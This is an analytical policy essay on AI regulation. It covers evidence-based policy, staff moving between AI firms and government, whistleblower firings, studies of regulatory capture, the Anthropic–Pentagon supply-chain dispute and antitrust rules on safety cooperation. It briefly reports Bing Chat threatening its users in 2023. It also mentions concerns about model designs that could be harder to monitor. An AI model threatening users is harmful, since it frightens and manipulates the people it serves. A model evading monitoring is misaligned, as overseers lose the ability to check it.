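Some people argue that governments should wait for stronger evidence before they impose strict rules on AI. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted regulators to first establish how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Their concern is sensible, because a rule based on a bad forecast could impose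 costs for years without preventing any harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that waiting for evidence can stop it from appearing. Companies decide much of what outsiders learn. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. Companies fund or employ many of the researchers who might study these harms. The paper points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

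Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce information.

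The paper lists 15 measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its February 2025 assessment, Britain and the United States had each put only one fully in place, a government AI institute, while the EU had nine fully in place and five partly. California's frontier AI act has since added some of these measures at state level.

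The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Disclosure rules are hardly "highly committal", and the California report that Bommasani helped to lead recommended several of the measures on Casper and colleagues' list. They still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts the development or release of a model, and distinguishing process from substance doesn't resolve that.

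Casper and colleagues are less convincing on cost. They argue that registering models would involve a little extra paperwork, which seems right. But outside assessments can be expensive. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits on that one incident. Casper and colleagues respond that the largest developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, but that argument applies less to a smaller company that would have to start from nothing.

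They also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The article later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is limited in a similar way, because honest sceptics and lobbyists seeking delay may both ask for more research.

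One way to judge whether a company's call for evidence is sincere is to ask whether it supports rules that would produce that evidence. If a company calls for proof of harm but opposes incident reports, its call is hard to take at face value. Tran and colleagues say that the lack of citations in business comments conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, but they did not check whether the companies making those calls were the ones that cited little. Public comments would allow that check, because many state a position on disclosure rules and give the evidence for it.

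The Hugging Face attack supports Casper and colleagues' main point, because outsiders could study it only with OpenAI's consent and within an agreed scope. A regulator wanting to investigate further would have needed the same consent or a legal power to demand the evidence.

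## Staff who change employers or speak out

Many employees of an AI company have seen internal records that outside investigators can see only with the company's consent. Employees take much of what they know to their next job, and a few tell the public about it.

### What people take with them

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer knows how it trains its models, which of its tests are weak and whom to call with a question. This knowledge is useful to a government testing institute, which would otherwise depend on the developer for it. The researcher may also want former colleagues to succeed, or may have fallen out with them.

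Financial ties are easier to trace than loyalties. Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest only after employees have stayed for a set time. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon therefore gained nothing from Anthropic's valuation, but still owned shares in OpenAI, a previous employer.

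Confidentiality agreements also bar former employees from revealing secrets, and non-disparagement agreements can bar them from criticising the company at all. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

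### Kinds of move

Permanent moves are the simplest to record. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, went to the Commerce Department and became CAISI's acting head in July, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fellowships such as Anthropic's can also lead to permanent jobs. Some people, like Tim Rocktäschel, hold dual appointments and never fully move.

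Two arrangements from autumn 2026 come close to secondments, in which a person works inside one organisation while still employed by another. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, and OpenAI ran a pilot that placed METR and Redwood Research staff inside the company to assess its safety systems. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, adds that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

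A policy fellowship usually places a researcher in a government office for a fixed period. The invitations that Wincott and colleagues studied include advertisements for fellowships, but these don't show who took up the fellowship or what they worked on.

People can advise AI developers while keeping their other jobs. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. In its *Advice Letter* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered his decisions in office and the information and influence he could offer the company as a former prime minister. British rules normally bar former ministers from lobbying the government for two years after they leave office, which for Sunak meant until July 2026. Critics call such appointments a "revolving door", which the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and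 oversight* describes as one route to regulatory capture.

### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

Collin Burns was one of several safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Burns later worked at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns to direct CAISI. Burns gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country for the job, then lost it after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

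A Commerce Department official described the change more blandly, thanking Burns and saying the department had "decided to move in a different direction". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall. These accounts can both be true, but they complicate a count of job moves, because one suggests a very short directorship and the other an appointment that was never completed.

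There was a good case for hiring Burns. Few people outside the developers have worked on frontier models, and a director with that experience is more likely to notice when a company's answer is incomplete. But CAISI tests Anthropic's models and those of its rivals, and although giving up shares removes a financial interest, friendships with former colleagues remain. If CAISI had praised Anthropic or criticised OpenAI, people would have questioned the result even if the testing was sound.

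US law has separate rules for officials' finances, their former employers and their lobbying after they leave:

- **Financial interests:** Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch officials from working on particular matters that would affect their own finances. They can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver, so divestment isn't always compulsory.
- **Former employers:** Ethics regulations generally keep officials out of matters involving a specific former employer for a year after they leave it, unless their agency authorises them to take part.
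- **Leaving government:** Senior officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year.

People joining the government from industry face no general waiting period. Giving up the equity would have dealt with Burns's financial interest in Anthropic, but without authorisation Burns might still have had to avoid work on Anthropic's testing agreement for up to a year. That would have been awkward for a director whose centre had agreements with only a few developers, though a deputy could have handled Anthropic's tests.

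Burns had also worked for OpenAI, but the reported concern was only about Anthropic. This suggests that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic mattered more than any general objection to hiring from companies that CAISI tests. Fall had spent much of his career in government, including as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, but he resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason.

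In Britain, a department initially allowed a much closer tie. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, planned to take a senior international role at Anthropic while still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Chi Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter of 4 September 2026. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in the commercial discussions, which ARIA's executives handled separately with outside lawyers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

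Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September but agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The same day, the Business and Trade Committee asked the government to publish its conflict assessment (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Publishing it would be useful, because outsiders can't judge the safeguards without knowing what they were. Burns lost a public job after giving up a financial tie to Anthropic, while Clifford got permission to work for Anthropic and a public body at once. Neither government seems to have applied a rule the public could have predicted.

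### Open letters and resignations

Employees can also address governments without leaving their jobs. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and was 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026).

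Not all these signatures were dissent. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI said in its own statement that it hoped to contribute to such work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the statement. An earlier letter that year put employees in more direct conflict with management. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI staff urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

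Coxon's resignation reached far more people than most letters do: the post announcing it, which warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had more than 115 million views within days. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. His account is therefore good evidence of what some insiders believe, but it doesn't reveal any hidden misconduct.

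After quitting OpenAI, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on its safety team, wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and was not taking enough care as it hurried from one launch to the next. Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use several layers of protection so that one human mistake doesn't cause a disaster, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

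### Whistleblower protection

Staff can lose their jobs for talking privately to outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with that person.

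The three dismissed employees had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to monitor. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They deny the leak and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published details of the alleged misconduct.

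The firings could still discourage contact. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That fear could hamper the outside auditor that OpenAI has promised to hire. Clear rules would help. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, so they know roughly what is allowed.

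Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the two events were unrelated.

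The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would partly fill this gap in the United States. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security flaws, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond adequately to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed its passage in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover reports of some conduct that is dangerous but legal, though a general warning like Coxon's about where the whole industry is heading may not be specific enough to qualify.

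### Whether safety researchers should leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to researchers at frontier developers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with the companies' goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would behave worse. In November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* quoted him as saying that researchers who care about humanity should reconsider their work.

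Bengio also wants to recruit these researchers. His non-profit, LawZero, has commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he writes in his letter that it needs people. He is one of the employers who would benefit if readers followed his advice, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

He concedes that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders do. Some also have direct influence over a model. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left.

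Staff can also put pressure on a company from within. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies listen partly because they fear losing talent. He urges Anthropic employees to object to a draft federal law the company had promoted, which he thinks would make dangerous training too hard to stop. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft, but only after a public outcry, so the example doesn't show how much internal objections add to outside pressure.

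Whether an employee should leave depends heavily on who would replace them and what they would do next. If the employer could easily find an equally careful replacement, a researcher gives up little influence by leaving and may do more good at an understaffed evaluator. Someone who can stop a bad decision has a stronger reason to stay. If every safety-minded employee left, auditors would also have fewer people inside the company willing to explain its records.

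Benton's move to METR keeps that expertise in use, but it raises the same question as Burns's appointment. The federal one-year rule doesn't apply to METR, a private non-profit, so METR has to decide for itself when Benton may assess Anthropic.

### Turning careers into data

News reports make it easy to list departures. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, names several people who left AI companies after raising concerns. Such a list can't show whether safety researchers leave more often than other staff, because it doesn't say how many stayed. That requires a rate:

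Departure rate = departures / total years that the people in the group spent in their jobs

The 867 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name on its first day could serve as a starting group for measuring departures. Suppose 60 of them left their employers at an even pace over the following year. They would have worked half a year each on average, or 30 years in total, and the other 807 would have worked 807 years. The rate would be 60 / 837, or about 7.2 departures per 100 years of work. If 12 of the 60 joined governments or non-profit evaluators, the rate for those moves would be about 1.4.

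To interpret these numbers, a researcher would need the same rates for colleagues who didn't sign. Signers may be unusually worried about AI and so more likely to quit, or unusually confident that their employer will listen and so more likely to stay.

| Source | What it provides | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pages, author lists and signed letters | Names and employers on a given date | Leave out anonymous signers and staff who don't publish |
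| Public profiles and CVs | Job titles, employers, start and end dates | People update them late and omit short jobs; staff in secret work may have none |
| Disclosure forms and official advice letters | Dates, outside posts and sometimes shareholdings | Mostly cover senior officials and former ministers |
| Resignation posts and news reports | Stated reasons for leaving | Favour prominent people and dramatic exits; miss people who leave quietly |

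Short jobs are a particular problem when tracking AI staff. Staff lists saved every January would miss Coxon's four months at Anthropic, Fall's three months at CAISI and Burns's four days. Monthly lists would catch the first two.

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), tracked AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 and linked their departures to fewer AI startups among those universities' students. Their data end before most of today's safety teams existed and don't cover moves into government. But researchers could use the same approach to follow people who write safety papers through every later job.

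Some people will disappear from the records. They should count only up to the last date a source confirms their job. Treating them as if they had stayed would understate the departure rate, especially if many left for classified government work.

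## Undue influence and open disputes

When staff move between a company and a regulator, the two can become too close for independent judgement. Relations can also break down, as they did in 2026 when the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products from its systems. Antitrust law can discourage competing developers from talking to one another about safety.

### The three parts of a capture claim

A claim of regulatory capture must show that industry influence caused a policy outcome that harms the public interest. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, which is looser than Carpenter and Moss's but still rules out two common accusations. A bad rule that officials write without industry's help is an ordinary mistake rather than capture, and a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has influenced policy but not captured it.

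The fight over state AI laws shows how hard this test is to pass. In 2025 Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the proposal from a tax bill (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, appeared to have failed by 2 December (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

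Nine days later President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The order is a policy outcome that gave the companies part of what they wanted. Whether it harmed the public depends on whether the state laws do more good than harm. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but it based that figure on its own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

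The hardest part to prove is that the companies' lobbying caused the order. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, had supported the proposal that the Senate rejected, so the administration might have issued the order without any lobbying. Early drafts or messages could help settle this if they showed that officials had planned something else before the companies intervened.

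### Evidence from interviews

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence on US AI policy in January and February 2024. They spoke to people in government, research and civil society, found through lists of experts, web searches and referrals. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British think tanks. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

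Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, for example by arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, came up in 10. Interviewees in nine mentioned companies releasing or withholding information to suit themselves.

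These numbers reflect the concerns of a small group of well-informed people. They don't measure how often companies use each method, let alone how often it works. The interviewer gave people a table of methods, which they could add to, and asked which were most relevant, so the table may have shaped their answers. Even if the researchers had chosen experts at random, 10 interviews out of 17 would be compatible with anything from about a third to four-fifths of all experts.

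Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI reflected regulatory capture. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to agree on what the public interest is.

In one of their examples, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This suggests that Microsoft had unusually good access, but it doesn't show that the company changed any policy, which capture would require.

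### Evidence from news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings and retaliation against whistleblowers. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The articles came from two samples, which gave very different results.

| | Articles shared by researchers | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
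| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| How the team chose them | Random draw from 100 articles that experts had collected | Random draw from 181 articles on AI regulation, spread over three periods |
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The experts deliberately collected articles about capture, so their sample was bound to contain many examples of it. Lobbying appears in 10 of their 25 articles but only two of the 75 from Reuters. That is 12% of all the articles, but a different mix of the two samples could have produced any figure between 3% and 40%.

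The Reuters sample is fairer, though still selective. It covers the months around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and includes only articles with words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "regulation" in their titles. At least one mechanism appeared in 64 of the 75 articles, or 85%.

The list covers conduct whether or not it changed a policy, so the 85% figure is not the share of AI policy that companies captured. The conduct includes hyping a product, complaining about unfair rules, and disregarding privacy or copyright law, even if the company then loses in court.

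The mechanisms were also hard to identify consistently. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. This probably removed some mistakes, but another team might have reached a very different total.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still want policymakers to treat its extent as an emergency, which goes beyond what their data can support.

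Neither study can provide a rate of capture, because a rate requires a list of policy decisions:

Capture rate = decisions that meet all three parts of the test / all decisions examined

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A researcher could apply the test to a random sample of those bills. The sample should include bills that failed, because blocking a useful bill can also be capture.

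### Companies' expertise, defeats and requests for rules

Keeping companies at a distance would also have drawbacks. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, partly because officials can see little of how developers build their models. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited their employer. Officials need enough expertise of their own to tell the two apart.

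Companies also lose policy fights, which is evidence against complete capture. In 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. That November, Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, so that it would not override stronger state laws. But public defeats are weak evidence about industry influence on proposals that officials quietly drop before a vote.

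Some developers have asked for regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing in June 2026, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). In September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company supported the federal framework proposed by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, NDTV Profit reported. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

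Critics suspect that such requests protect the companies that make them. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, described Amodei's September proposals as part of a series of attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that a large company can ask for a law that requires what it already does, which costs it little and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

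The importance of this effect depends on how hard it already is to compete. Another interviewee dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers when a single training run costs a billion dollars. But Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in August 2026 that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, compliance could become a larger share of the cost of entering the market. The FRONTIER Act would exempt most start-ups, because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it would still add costs for a company that had nearly caught up with the leaders.

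Trahan's revision offers a way to test companies' motives. When OpenAI endorsed the framework, the bill would have benefited the company by stopping states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. If OpenAI still supports the bill without that benefit, its interest in federal safety rules will be easier to believe.

### Safeguards against capture

Many of the proposed safeguards would make officials less dependent on companies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, research funding that doesn't come from industry, and access for civil society groups before officials draft a bill. They also want stricter ethics reviews for people who move between companies and government, but accept that governments need those people's skills. Collin Burns's brief appointment at CAISI illustrated this trade-off. Birhane and colleagues favour independent audits,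 public campaigns, and binding rules for officials' dealings with companies, modelled on those in tobacco control.

There is little evidence that these measures prevent capture. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings might help slightly, and another considered existing US disclosure laws effective.

The evidence for public campaigns is better but less direct. Birhane and colleagues cite research finding strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence that it can affect voting. They acknowledge that civil society's efforts to hold tobacco, drug and oil companies to account have often fallen short. Technical staff may not be enough either, since UK AISI has many and still needs developers' permission to test their models.

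### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In Anthropic's account of the dispute, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

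The Pentagon saw these terms as infringing on the military's authority, but Anthropic refused to change them. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, although the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another developer instead. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

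The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, on federal procurement |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation |
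| Does it require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The courts applied laws with different wording, so they disagreed less about supply-chain risk than their rulings suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they held that intentions didn't matter under the broader law they were applying. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product.

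The courts disagreed on whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. The California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The appeals court attributed the Pentagon's actions to the contract dispute, noting that it had continued to seek Anthropic's business during the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the majority's reading would let the government apply the same label to any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked. According to National Law Review, even a software supplier that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a risk. The ruling might discourage other developers from setting limits on military use.

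On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Contact during the dispute

The appeals ruling did not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, and the company kept talking to other officials. In May, two months after Hegseth's decision, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic. That summer Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, led the negotiations that ended export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

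On 15 September Brown discussed AI safety remotely with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Michael had helped lead the failed talks over military use, but the Pentagon had not cut off contact completely. The Pentagon said it remained in touch with frontier developers but had not changed its position on Anthropic.

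A count of meetings might show Anthropic's contact with the US government rising in 2026, because the company had to negotiate export controls and fight a ban. Researchers should therefore record the purpose of each contact and the agency involved. If they treated the government as one organisation, they would miss that one department was testing Anthropic's models while another was removing them.

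Existing safeguards did little to prevent the dispute. Section 4713 normally requires that a company get notice and a chance to respond before it is designated, and Anthropic argues that Hegseth bypassed these steps. The appeals court considered any lapse harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed the decision. The law also requires officials to consider less intrusive measures, but the court accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Clearer contracts might help in future, but Anthropic and the Pentagon already had a written policy when the Pentagon asked for broader terms.

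Negotiation worked better for the export controls, which lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department gave up little by lifting them, because it reserved the right to reconsider, as Lau and colleagues note. The argument with the Pentagon was harder to settle because each side wanted the final say over how the military could use Claude.

### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some they might make for safety reasons. If two developers agree to delay their next models, they are also agreeing to limit what customers can buy. Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others under a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that a joint delay might fall into the first category, and that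 arguments about public safety tend to do badly even under the rule of reason.

The uncertainty can prevent much simpler contact. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw that may affect a rival's model might have to consult a company lawyer before calling the rival. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not discussed how to stop distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's, and had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it.

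Competitors also have less official guidance on cooperation since the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines in late 2024. Getting an official opinion on a specific plan can take months.

Antitrust concerns could limit the access developers give the government. Several companies might be willing to let officials test a model for 90 days before release, but not if their rivals could release sooner. They would need to agree on the 90 days together, and that agreement could raise antitrust problems.

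Much of this evidence comes from companies and people who want the law changed. The article recommends a bill whose sponsors its writers advised. It concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also keep developers from cooperating, so a company that doesn't want to cooperate could use antitrust law as an excuse.

OpenAI doesn't think it needs special permission to work with competitors on safety. Lehane said in September that the company had been doing so with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation between airlines. Amodei had just called for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" as part of a plan to slow AI development. The two positions may be compatible, since sharing technical findings is legally safer than agreeing on when to train or release a model. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for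 a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. This looked to him like an attempt to keep out challengers. Regulation can keep out challengers, but a pause by the leading companies alone would give everyone else time to catch up. A pause would protect the leading companies only if the law made their competitors pause too, or if the leading companies used the talks to coordinate on something other than safety.

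The Justice Department was more encouraging. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In 2014 the department and the FTC reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, but that statement doesn't necessarily cover the most controversial agreements, which concern the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the need for an exemption as an open question.

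### The Banks-Schiff bill

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would protect some of this cooperation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of serious risk, including theft by countries such as China, help with building weapons, and loss of human control over AI.

| Contact between developers | Present position | Under the bill |
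|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of a security threat | Some of it is probably legal, but companies are cautious | Protected |
| Lending staff or software to reduce a threat | Depends on the arrangement | Protected |
| Agreeing to delay training or release | Legally risky | Protected after written notice to the Justice Department |
| Fixing prices | Illegal | Illegal |

Companies would have to act in good faith and almost entirely to reduce one of the six risks. If sued, they would have to prove this. They would also need internal controls to limit other uses of any information they received. The Justice Department could ask a court to block a joint delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

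*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), a summary of the bill, concentrates on Chinese distillation of American models. According to the summary, price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. The bill applies that list only to sharing information and assistance, not to joint delays. A delay intended to raise prices should still fail the test of purpose, but applying the list to delays too would remove any doubt. Google supports the bill and says it would give the industry "clear rules of the road" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

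The bill requires companies to notify the Justice Department but not to get its approval. It sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a delay can last. The department would have to keep the notices secret, so several developers could agree to hold back their next models without the public knowing about the agreement. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a notice might describe a flaw that attackers could exploit. The department could still publish the number of notices each year and the kinds of risk they describe.

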